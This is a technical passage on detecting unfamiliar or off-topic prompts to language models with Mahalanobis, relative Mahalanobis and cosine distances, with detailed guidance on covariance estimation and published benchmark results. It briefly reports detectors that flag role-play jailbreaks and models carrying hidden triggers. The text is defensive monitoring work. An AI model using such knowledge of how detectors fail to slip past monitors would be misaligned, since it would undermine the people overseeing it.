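Here d₀ is the Mahalanobis distance to a background set with its own mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. In the simulation, the background is the same data without class labels. It has nearly the same mean and spread as each class on the 1,023 uninformative axes, so these axes add nearly the same amount to both squared distances, and the subtraction cancels it. The difference is about 56 for unfamiliar points and about 0 for familiar ones, and the AUROC rises to 1. Squaring matters because half the difference of the squared distances is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a ratio of two Gaussian densities. Subtracting the unsquared distances gives a different ranking that doesn't have this interpretation.

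Most prompt collections have no classes, so Ren and colleagues later used a broad outside corpus as the background. For a summarizer, they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and a background Gaussian to 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of English web pages. To score summaries instead of articles, they fitted the background to summaries the model had generated, so it required no human-written summaries.

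A negative score roughly indicates that a text belongs to the reference domain, and a positive score that it doesn't. The sign is only a rough guide because the formula omits the determinants of the reference and background covariance matrices, |Σ| and |Σ₀|. If the reference set is more compact than the background, the two densities are equal at a score of log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|, which is above zero. A builder should therefore use calibration prompts to set the threshold instead of setting it at zero.

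The background corpus determines which differences count. The three queries from the two-dimensional example show how much it can matter. Both backgrounds below have the same mean as the reference set, (3, 1), but the first is wider on the second axis and the other is wider on the first axis:

| Query | d², no background | d²_rel, background variances 4 and 4 | d²_rel, background variances 16 and 0.25 |
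|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 2.25 | 0 | 1.69 |
| (3, 2.5) | 9 | 8.44 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | 6.25 | 3.75 | 1.69 |

The query (3, 2.5) is the least familiar of the three with one background and the most familiar with the other. A direction does not affect the score if the background varies in it exactly as the reference set does. If the background varies less than the reference set in some direction, the result is worse, because the score falls as queries move farther out in that direction. This is a reason to choose a broad background.

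If the veterinary assistant's background were general web text, any medical content would make a prompt seem more familiar. A background of medical questions about people would cancel much of the medical vocabulary and leave mainly what distinguishes animals from people, so an owner's question about her own prednisone should stand out more. Ren and colleagues found that replacing one web corpus with another barely changed their translation results, but both corpora were broad, so this is weak evidence about choosing between web text and medical questions, which differ more.

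Subtraction can also make detection worse. For the legal texts that none of the translation scores flagged, the AUROC was 0.51 with the plain distance on the input and 0.39 with the relative distance, so the relative score usually ranked them as more familiar than the reference domain. Subtraction also doubles storage and computation, to two matrices (134 MB) and about 34 million multiplications per query.

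### Tight groups of unfamiliar prompts

Even a well-fitted distance can rank a whole group of unfamiliar prompts as more familiar than the reference set. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, explains this by splitting a group's average squared Mahalanobis distance into two parts. With ν as the group's own mean and C_G as its covariance matrix,

average d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹ C_G)

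The first term measures how far the group's center lies from the reference mean, and the second, the trace of a matrix product, measures how widely the group spreads around its own center. For the reference set itself, the first term is 0 and the second equals the number of dimensions, so reference prompts in the two-dimensional example have an average squared distance of 2. Unfamiliar prompts packed closely around (5, 1) have a squared distance of only about 1, although their center is one standard deviation from the reference mean. In 4,096 dimensions, the reference average is 4,096, so a compact group can lie much farther from the reference mean and still score below that average.

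Saghir observed such reversals with nine features that summarize how hidden states change across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. With ordinary tweets as the reference set, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.44 for hateful tweets, although a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.64 on the same features. The hateful tweets were centered farther from the reference set but varied less than ordinary tweets. With ironic tweets as the unfamiliar group, the score again fell below 0.5, and so did a distance based on the ten nearest neighbors, so switching to neighbors does not reliably fix the problem. However, the same distance ranked spam and jailbreaks correctly, and ten further tests showed no other clear reversal.

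Adding a second threshold to flag unusually small distances would help only if the tight group scored below nearly all familiar prompts. An AUROC of 0.44 implies that the two groups overlap heavily, so this threshold would mostly reject familiar prompts.

Differences in prompt length can make a score seem to work when it doesn't. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC of a different score based on hidden states dropped from 0.92 to 0.53 on spam. Any of the scores in this section could mislead in the same way if familiar and unfamiliar test prompts differ in length.

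### Choosing a score

The scores take little enough compute that a builder can calculate several from the same stored vectors and compare them on held-out categories. The table lists what each score requires.

| Score | What to store | Multiplications per query | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to the mean | One vector (16 KB) | About 4,000 | One topic, too few prompts for a covariance matrix, and vector lengths that carry no useful information |
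| Cosine distance to the closest vector | All reference vectors (164 MB) | 41 million | Several topics without labels, and a reference set free of stray prompts |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | Mean and inverse covariance matrix (67 MB) | 17 million | One main cluster, spread that differs by direction, and many more prompts than vector entries |
| Mahalanobis distance, class means | The same matrix plus 16 KB per class; class labels for fitting | 17 million, plus about 4,000 per class | Several labelled topics with similar spread |
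| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Two means and two matrices (134 MB); a background corpus for fitting | 34 million | Near-OOD prompts that differ from familiar ones in only a few directions |
| Nearest-neighbor score, k above 1 | All reference vectors (164 MB) and a value for k | 41 million | Clusters of unknown number or irregular shape, and a reference set that may contain a few strays |

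## Estimating a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions

A covariance matrix for vectors with D entries has D(D + 1)/2 free entries (Pourahmadi's survey *Covariance Estimation*, 2011), so for D = 4,096 there are 8,390,656 numbers to estimate. The veterinary practice's 3,000 reference prompts provide 3,000 × 4,096 measurements, or about 12.3 million, which is fewer than two per unknown number. The mean is much easier to estimate because it has only 4,096 entries.

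Errors in the estimated covariance matrix matter because the Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse. If the estimated variance in some direction is a hundred times too small, that direction counts a hundred times too much in the squared distance. Below, Σ is the true covariance matrix of familiar prompts and S is the estimate from n reference prompts.

### Fewer prompts than dimensions

Subtracting the mean from n vectors leaves at most n − 1 independent directions, because the differences add up to zero. S therefore has a rank of at most n − 1, where rank is the number of independent directions in which it has any variance. Subtracting C class means instead lowers this limit to n − C. With 3,000 prompts and one mean, S has zero variance in at least 1,097 of its 4,096 directions. It therefore has no inverse, and the distance formula would divide by zero in those directions.

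Numerical libraries offer a pseudoinverse for such cases, which replaces each positive eigenvalue λ with 1/λ and leaves each zero as zero. The calculation runs without an error message, but directions in which the reference vectors don't vary get no weight. Suppose vectors have three entries and the third is 0 in every reference vector. A query that equals the mean except for a 50 in the third entry gets a distance of 0, the score for maximum familiarity. The score also can't rank the reference prompts themselves if all n = 3,000 of their vectors are linearly independent, because each then has a squared distance of exactly (n − 1)²/n, or about 2,998.

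Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of estimating S from too few examples. They used RoBERTa, an encoder whose hidden-state vectors have 768 entries, and fine-tuned it to recognize the request categories in ROSTD from five examples each. With S computed from those 60 examples, the AUROC for unfamiliar requests was 0.850. It rose to 0.989 when they computed S from about 30,000 examples, using the same hidden states without retraining the model.

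### Slightly more prompts than dimensions

Collecting 5,000 prompts makes S invertible but doesn't make it accurate. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, the size of the error has an exact formula:

1. The squared distances of the fitting prompts average D(n − 1)/n, which is about 4,095.
2. The inverse of S is too large on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − D − 2). Error in the estimated mean adds a factor of 1 + 1/n.
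3. New prompts from the same source therefore average D(1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − D − 2) = 4,096 × 1.0002 × 4,999/902, or about 22,700.

With n fitting prompts, none of them can have a squared distance above (n − 1)²/n, which is 4,998 here. The squared distances of new familiar prompts have a standard deviation of only about 1,200 around their average, so a threshold set on the fitting prompts flags nearly all new familiar prompts.

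The cause is the spread of the eigenvalues of S. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, so every direction has a true variance of 1. For large n and D, the eigenvalues of S still spread out between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)², where β = D/n. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) uses this result, the Marchenko-Pastur law, to analyze the distance. For 5,000 prompts, β is 0.8192, so the range is about 0.009 to 3.63. A direction at the bottom of the range gets a weight of 1/0.009, or about 111, instead of the correct weight of 1.

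Setting the threshold on separate calibration prompts stops the false alarms, but the wrong weights still make the ranking noisier. Suppose unfamiliar prompts have the same covariance matrix as familiar ones and a mean 15 standard deviations away in one direction. The large-sample approximation for normal data then gives these results:

| Reference prompts | n/D | Average squared distance of new familiar prompts | AUROC |
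|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 22,700 | 0.77 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 8,200 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 6,900 | 0.91 |
| 20,000 | 4.9 | 5,150 | 0.94 |
| 40,960 | 10 | 4,550 | 0.95 |
| Σ known exactly | – | 4,096 | 0.96 |

In this approximation, the gap between the groups, measured against the random spread of the scores, is multiplied by √(1 − D/n), so it reaches zero when n equals D. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, saw this in a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and two familiar groups of 1,000 points that shared one covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbors, stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per group, the Mahalanobis results came closer to those of the local outlier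 factor.

Thresholds can fail just as badly on real vectors. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in product photographs using features from image classifiers. They took their threshold from the chi-square distribution, which squared distances follow when the vectors are normally distributed and Σ is known. In one test they aimed to flag 0.3% of flawless products and flagged 99.8%. Adding altered copies of the training photographs reduced this to 13.5% for the smaller of two networks and 44.7% for the larger. Both rates are still far above the target, so the chi-square formula is a poor substitute for setting the threshold with calibration prompts.

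### Using only the diagonal

The simplest remedy ignores all covariances. With s_j² as the variance of coordinate j, the squared distance becomes

d²(h) = Σ_j (h_j − μ_j)² / s_j²

where Σ_j means a sum over the coordinates. This requires 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million numbers. With 5,000 normally distributed prompts, the average is about 4,095 for fitting prompts and 4,098 for new ones, so the gap almost disappears.

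The diagonal formula leaves out correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. A query one unit above the mean in both is consistent with that correlation, while a query one unit above in one and one unit below in the other is not. The full squared distances are about 1 and 200, but the diagonal formula gives 2 for both. Leaving out correlations can make detection much worse in practice. In their best network layer, Rippel and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.967 with a full (regularized) matrix and 0.851 with a diagonal one.

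The distances rank differently on other data. When Maciejewski and colleagues compared Euclidean, diagonal and full distances on two image classifiers, each distance failed badly at least once. The diagonal distance was the best at detecting house numbers with one classifier, but with the other its FAR@95 on random-noise images was 54%, compared with 0% for the full distances.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) got useful results on decoders from a diagonal distance with only 200 reference prompts. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 entries per vector. Their method computes a diagonal distance for the change in the last token's hidden state from each layer to the next, then combines the resulting 28 to 48 layer scores using a small regularized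 covariance matrix. It flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues left out each reference prompt in turn, refitted the small matrix and scored the omitted prompt. They aimed to flag 10% of clean prompts but flagged 12.5% to 15.7% on average in their tests of models with hidden triggers. They attribute this to the small sample. Another possible cause is that the coordinate means and variances were apparently still computed from all 200 prompts, including the one being scored. In 4,096 dimensions, even a diagonal fit to 200 prompts puts new prompts about 2% farther out in squared distance than the prompts used in the fit. That difference can noticeably raise the share flagged when the scores are narrowly distributed.

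### Ridge and shrinkage

A ridge keeps the covariances and adds a constant ε to every variance:

S_ridge = S + εI

Here I is the identity matrix. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least ε, so the inverse exists for any number of prompts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) computes its Mahalanobis baseline on language model activations this way. The method assumes that familiar prompts vary at least a little in every direction, including directions with no variation in the sample. Since ε is a variance, a value that works for one model or layer can be far too large or too small for another.

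Shrinkage avoids this by tying the constant to the average variance m, which is the sum of the diagonal of S divided by D:

S_shrunk = (1 − α)S + αmI

At α = 0 this is the original S, and at α = 1 the score ranks prompts by Euclidean distance. For values in between, the ranking is the same as with a ridge of ε = αm/(1 − α), so α = 0.1 ranks prompts the same way as a ridge of one ninth of the average variance.

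In the example with 5,000 prompts and a true variance of 1, setting α = 0.1 narrows the range of eigenvalues from 0.009–3.63 to about 0.11–3.37 and reduces the largest weight from 111 to 9. With 3,000 prompts, the missing directions get a variance of 0.1m instead of zero, so a query that differs from the mean in one of them gets a high score. But shrinkage doesn't change the eigenvectors, so it can't correct errors in their directions.

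The Ledoit-Wolf method computes α from the data. With x_k as the k-th reference vector after subtracting the mean, and ‖·‖² as the sum of a matrix's squared entries, it uses

α̂ = min(1, (1/n²) Σ_k ‖x_k x_kᵀ − S‖² / ‖S − mI‖²)

The numerator estimates the sampling error in S, and the denominator measures how far S is from a multiple of the identity matrix, so shrinkage increases with sampling error. For large samples, this α̂ minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix, and computing it requires no unfamiliar prompts. Large variances contribute most to that error, but the distance depends on the inverse of the matrix, where small variances contribute most, so the best α for detection may be different.

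Talur and colleagues compared these estimators on four sets of user requests, with 20 repetitions each:

| Reference set | Prompts used for S | Unregularized | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-Coarse, 5 per category | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS, 5 per category | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, 5 per category | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
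| CLINC150, 5 per category | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150, 10 per category | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The largest gain was on ROSTD-Coarse, a version of ROSTD with only three categories, where shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests, the share of familiar requests rejected fell from 66% to 16%. Shrinkage no longer helped with 1,500 prompts, about twice the number of dimensions. The three remedies gave nearly the same results here.

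The limit on the rank of S depends only on n and D, so it also applies to larger models, but the number of prompts needed in practice may differ. On ROSTD, most of the improvement came within the first 400 prompts, although S was still singular then. This suggests that fine-tuning on a few categories had concentrated the variance in a small number of directions. A chat model not fine-tuned on the reference categories may spread its variance more widely, so neither 400 prompts nor α = 0.1 is a safe default for it.

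### Dropping directions with little variance

Principal-component truncation keeps the k directions with the largest variances and discards the rest:

d²(h) = Σ_{j ≤ k} lⱼ²/λⱼ

Here lⱼ is again the query's distance from the mean along direction j. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) choose k so that the retained directions account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance along the direction at the 95% cutoff is still more than 1% of the largest. On embeddings from three image models, their truncated distance beat both the plain Mahalanobis and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 averages.

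Rippel and colleagues found the opposite. Discarding directions that together held 1% of the variance reduced their AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934, while keeping only those directions gave 0.961. Flawless products hardly varied in the low-variance directions, but defective ones did. The two results may differ because a scratch on a familiar object is a subtler change than a picture from another dataset. Rippel and colleagues also used Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which had already limited the noise that truncation is supposed to remove.

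Evidence from language models gives some reason to keep the low-variance directions. Min and colleagues report that the most useful anomalies appeared in coordinates where clean prompts varied little. Feng and colleagues plotted activations from their 32-billion-parameter safety classifier and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line. Adding the Mahalanobis distance helped most on failures far from that line, in directions where familiar conversations varied little. Truncation fitted only to familiar conversations could have discarded those directions.

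A builder who truncates can still account for the discarded directions by taking the squared length of the query's component in them, dividing it by their average variance, and adding the result to d². This treats the discarded directions as equally variable. *TrajGuard* (2026) instead reduces language model hidden states to principal components and then shrinks the covariance matrix within that smaller space.

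### Correcting the eigenvalues one by one

Shrinkage moves all eigenvalues toward m by the same rule. Gavish and colleagues derive a separate correction for each. They assume that a vector is the sum of a signal confined to a few directions and noise with the same variance in every direction, and that n is at least D. With the noise variance scaled to 1, an eigenvalue λ of S above (1 + √β)² corresponds to a true signal variance of

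ℓ = ½(λ + 1 − β + √((λ + 1 − β)² − 4λ)) − 1

The direction gets a weight of 1/ℓ, and all directions with smaller eigenvalues get zero. Within this class of estimators, the rule has the lowest worst-case error for large samples.

With 5,000 prompts, an eigenvalue of 5 gives an estimated signal variance of ℓ ≈ 2.90. Subtracting the noise variance from the eigenvalue would give 4, which is too high because sampling error has inflated the eigenvalue. The estimated direction is also off by about 33 degrees on average for a signal this strong, and correcting the eigenvalue doesn't fix that. Signals with a variance below √β, or 0.91 here, don't produce eigenvalues that can be distinguished from noise.

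This method estimates the distance to the signal, which is not ideal for detecting unfamiliar prompts. A prompt that departs from the reference set only in a low-variance direction gets a distance of zero, as with the pseudoinverse. The correction is therefore best used when the builder has evidence that unfamiliar prompts differ in the high-variance directions.

### Robust estimation after kernel PCA

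Stray prompts in the reference set distort S even when n is large. If 20 of 10,000 prompts share an offset from the mean, that offset can add at most 10,000/20 = 500 to a squared distance, however large it is. Robust estimators try to exclude such prompts. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of vectors, usually a little over half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, then computes the mean and S from that subset.

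An estimator that uses only part of the data makes the shortage of prompts worse. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, it increased the gap between the points used for fitting and new points from the same source, even with more than five times as many points as dimensions. They conclude that it is unsuitable for high-dimensional data.

The remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first, for example with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA):

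1. Compute a similarity for every pair of reference vectors. A common choice is exp(−‖r_i − r_j‖²/2w²), where the builder chooses the width w.
2. Center the resulting n × n table and find its leading eigenvectors. They give each prompt new coordinates, say 100 of them.
3. Fit the robust mean and covariance matrix to these coordinates.

An ordinary covariance estimate from 5,000 prompts in 100 dimensions overstates the distance of new prompts by only about 2%, so some of the 5,000 can be discarded. The approach assumes that most reference prompts are clean and that the leading components separate unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones. It is also less reliable for very distant queries, because their similarity to every reference prompt is close to zero and they all end up at nearly the same point in the new coordinates. A builder should check that this point gets a high score.

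### Vector length and the geometry of the model

Scaling vectors to length 1 helped Müller and Hein's image classifiers, but it discards any information about familiarity that length carries. It also doesn't compensate for having too few prompts, because S still has rank at most n − 1.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studied a more flexible version on vision models. It divides a vector h by ‖h‖^γ, so γ = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and γ = 1 scales it to length 1. Averaged over 12 models and five sets of unfamiliar images, FAR@95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% at length 1 and 35.3% with γ chosen for each model. The effect of scaling to length 1 varied by model, lowering FAR@95 from 33.5% to 27.8% in one and raising it from 25.3% to 28.2% in another.

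They choose γ using two quantities computed from familiar images alone. The local intrinsic dimensionality is an estimate of how many directions the data vary in around a typical point, based on the distances to its 50 nearest neighbors. The spectral slope measures how quickly the logarithms of the eigenvalues fall from the largest to the smallest. Across models, detection was better when the product of the two was lower. For a single model, they compute the product for values of γ between −2 and 2 and pick the γ at the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range.

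Some of these models needed nearly all directions to detect unfamiliar images well, others needed only a few, and one got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions. A shortage of examples can't explain these differences, because the models had the whole ImageNet training set as a reference. A large reference set therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector. The values of γ come from vision models, so a builder would have to retest the selection rule on a language model's hidden states.

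### A few very large coordinates

Many transformers have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest, often at particular tokens. An exact Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the scale of individual coordinates, because it divides by their variances, and neither does the diagonal version. Most of the other remedies do depend on it. Suppose 4 of 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 250,000 and the others a variance of about 1:

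- The average variance m is about 245. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 then adds 24.5 to every direction. A direction with a variance of 0.1 ends up at 24.6 and one with a variance of 3 at 27.2, so S no longer distinguishes them.
- The 4 coordinates hold 99.6% of the total variance. A rule that keeps 99% of it discards everything else.
- The eigenvalues of S can differ by a factor of ten million or more. Numbers with 32 bits have only about seven significant digits, so the inverse may be mostly rounding error.

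Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting solves all three problems. The average variance is then 1, and shrinkage pulls S toward its own diagonal instead of toward a multiple of the identity matrix. The builder should divide queries by the same standard deviations, computed from the fitting prompts. If a coordinate hardly varies, the builder should set a lower limit on its standard deviation so that the division doesn't magnify rounding noise.

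A coordinate can also be large but nearly constant. Subtracting the mean removes this constant offset from the Mahalanobis distance, but the offset still affects cosine distance and scaling to length 1. If one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, every vector points within about 4 degrees of the same direction. Sorting the coordinates by mean and by standard deviation reveals both kinds.

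### Choosing by the ratio of prompts to dimensions

The ratio n/D is a reasonable starting point. The boundaries below are rules of thumb based on the formula for new prompts and the RoBERTa results.

| n/D | Prompts for D = 4,096 | Estimator to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Fewer than about 400 | Diagonal, compared with cosine and nearest-neighbor scores |
| 0.1 to 2 | 400 to 8,000 | Shrinkage, starting from the Ledoit-Wolf value, compared with the diagonal |
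| 2 to 10 | 8,000 to 41,000 | Lighter shrinkage, compared with truncation that keeps a term for the discarded directions |
| Above 10 | More than 41,000 | The ordinary inverse with a very small ridge |

The veterinary practice's 3,000 prompts have a ratio of 0.73, so it would start with shrinkage. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Count the distinct prompts in the fitting part, leaving out near-copies, and divide by D. Subtract the number of classes first if the score uses class means.
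2. Check for very large coordinates and divide all coordinates by their standard deviations.
3. Fit the estimator from the table with several values of α, for example 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Choose among them using a held-out category of the reference set, such as the thyroid questions.
4. Compare the average squared distance of the fitting prompts with that of prompts left out of the fit. If the second is much larger, increase α or reduce the number of dimensions.
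5. Set the threshold only on prompts left out of the fit. With a few hundred prompts in total, leave out one group at a time and repeat every step of the fit, including the coordinate means and variances.

With an ordinary inverse and plenty of prompts, the unsquared distance of new familiar prompts should be near √D. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. One of their models, Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584 entries per vector, so √D is about 60.

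Both covariance matrices in the relative Mahalanobis distance need this care. If the reference matrix comes from 5,000 prompts and the background matrix from 50,000, new familiar prompts average about 22,700 under the reference matrix and 4,460 under the background matrix, even if both sets have the same distribution. The difference is then about 18,200 instead of zero, and it retains most of the noise that the subtraction was meant to cancel. Using the same number of prompts and the same α for both matrices removes the difference in the averages, but their sampling errors remain independent, so a small reference set still limits the result.

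## Testing frozen models on off-topic prompts

Using a distance score takes the least work when the model is frozen (not fine-tuned) and the score is fitted only to familiar prompts. Several groups have tested how well this works on prompts from other sources. Some of their results also indicate how much it helps to fine-tune the model or add a few unfamiliar examples.

### Rejecting strange requests

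In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers tried to reject strange or harmful requests by their distance from ordinary requests for help. Their score is the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances, both fitted to the same helpful prompts:

score(h) = d²_full(h) − d²_diag(h)

Here d²_full uses the whole covariance matrix and d²_diag uses only its diagonal. The score resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance but doesn't need a background corpus. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, the query that fits the correlation gets about 1 − 2 = −1 and the one that breaks it gets about 200 − 2 = 198. The subtraction removes what each coordinate contributes separately, so the score mainly reflects unusual combinations of values. The score beat the plain Mahalanobis distance at every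 layer and model size.

The AUROC of about 0.85 without harmful examples was the best result across all layers and sizes, so a builder who has to choose a layer in advance would probably get a slightly lower score. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations using ten harmful examples, duplicated to match the number of helpful prompts. With those ten examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, slightly higher than the 52-billion-parameter model reached without them. A builder who already has a few examples of what to reject should therefore use them.

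All the unfamiliar prompts came from crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful replies, so these numbers don't measure how well the score catches off-topic prompts. The paper suggests that the method could keep a coding assistant away from other subjects but doesn't test this. The crowdworkers also wrote the two sets of prompts under different instructions, so the score may partly reflect differences in style.

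### LLaMA at four sizes

Liu and colleagues tested off-topic text on frozen LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. Their reference set was either posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, or sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset. The unfamiliar texts came from other datasets of factual questions, sentence pairs for logical inference, image captions, translation data and, only when 20 Newsgroups was the reference set, movie reviews. They represented each text by its last token and computed two scores, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance to class means and Zhou and colleagues' cosine distance to the closest reference vector.

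On these far-OOD texts, both distances reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with every model and both reference sets, and FAR@95 never exceeded 1%. The smallest model's results left little room for a larger one to improve.

Near-OOD requests were harder to flag. The table gives the AUROC, with FAR@95 in brackets, for tests that used half of the banking or travel categories in CLINC150 as the reference set and the other half as unfamiliar prompts.

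| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.896 (0.568) | 0.891 (0.587) | 0.895 (0.680) | 0.887 (0.738) |
| 13B | 0.905 (0.408) | 0.903 (0.514) | 0.942 (0.485) | 0.922 (0.730) |
| 30B | 0.895 (0.472) | 0.910 (0.424) | 0.926 (0.458) | 0.928 (0.523) |
| 65B | 0.951 (0.255) | 0.956 (0.200) | 0.959 (0.182) | 0.976 (0.076) |

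The 65B model has an AUROC of 0.951, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar banking requests, it still accepts a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. The 7B model accepts more than half.

Larger models did better overall, though the Mahalanobis results fell from 13B to 30B. Mahalanobis distance did better than cosine distance at 7B and 13B in both domains, while cosine distance did better at 30B and 65B. This may be because larger LLaMA models have longer vectors, up to 8,192 entries, while the number of reference prompts stays the same. That makes it harder to estimate the covariance matrix, which Mahalanobis distance needs and cosine distance doesn't.

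Liu and colleagues also tried two scores based on the model's next-token predictions. Both use the first token of each category name, such as "posi" for "positive". Maximum softmax probability takes the highest probability among these tokens as a measure of familiarity. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the tokens' logits, the raw values from which the model computes probabilities.

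On far-OOD texts, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 for softmax probability and from 0.37 to 0.65 for energy. On near-OOD requests, neither exceeded 0.83. This is unsurprising, because a frozen model given a movie sentence has no instruction to continue with the name of a sentiment. The sentence's hidden state can still reflect its subject and style, whether or not the model can name its category.

### What fine-tuning adds

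Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to write the category name after each familiar text. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With all the training data, the AUROC on banking requests rose from 0.896 to 0.958 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.891 to 0.964 for cosine distance, about as high as in the frozen 65B model. On travel requests, FAR@95 fell to below 5% for both distances, lower than at 65B. Far-OOD results barely changed because they were already nearly perfect.

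The softmax and energy scores improved more than the distances, reaching AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 across the four reference sets. They improved because the model had now learned to produce category names. They also declined more than the distances when training went on too long.

Fine-tuning the model to write the labels works better than the usual alternative, which replaces the part of the model that predicts tokens with a classifier over the categories. In a comparison on the sentiment data, all scores did worse with the classifier, and the distance scores dropped the most. Liu and colleagues' plots suggest that writing the labels works better because familiar texts form a tight cluster for each category, and these clusters stay clearly apart from the unfamiliar texts.

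This kind of fine-tuning requires category labels for the reference prompts. It may also require running a second model, because a model trained to name categories may not be suitable for writing replies. These results give a builder who only needs to catch far-OOD prompts little reason to fine-tune.

### One example per category

In a further test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 1, 5 or 10 examples per category and fitted the scores to equally small reference sets. The AUROCs were as follows:

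| Reference set | Score | 1 | 5 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| SST-2 | Cosine | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cosine | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Banking | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| Banking | Cosine | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
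| Travel | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Travel | Cosine | 0.910 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

The 0.500 values follow from the formula. With one example per category, each reference vector is its own class mean, so the covariance matrix is zero and has no inverse. If a pseudoinverse takes its place, every query gets a distance of 0 and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. With five examples in each of the two sentiment categories, the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has rank at most 8.

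Cosine distance's main advantage is that it works with very small samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is the better detector, but with all the data, the two distances' results never differ by more than 0.006, and each is ahead on at least one reference set. A regularized covariance matrix might remove some of the small-sample advantage. With one example per category, shrinkage couldn't help because the average variance is also zero, but a fixed ridge would turn the score into Euclidean distance to the closest example.

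### Are the vectors isotropic?

The even spread to which Liu and colleagues attribute cosine distance's good results on LLaMA is called isotropy. Vectors that favor some directions, as in a narrow cone, are anisotropic. The researchers measure anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors z of all pairs among n sentences:

anisotropy = |Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(z_i, z_j)| / (n² − n)

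LLaMA-7B scored 0.47 on CLINC150 as a whole, 0.53 on its travel requests and 0.55 on its banking requests. The encoder RoBERTa-large scored 0.999 on all three.

LLaMA's vectors are clearly more spread out than RoBERTa's, but an average cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, is far from isotropic. Independent random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average 0, and a typical pair would differ from that by only about 0.016. If all vectors have length 1, an average of 0.5 also means that half of their squared length comes from their shared mean vector. Some of this similarity comes from the texts, because CLINC150 consists of short requests to an assistant, and the narrower banking set has a higher average than the whole dataset. A more varied collection would probably have a lower average.

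Other researchers use "isotropic" more strictly. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) calls embeddings with average cosine similarities of 0.3 to 0.5 anisotropic, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) finds that neither BERT nor Llama produces isotropic word vectors.

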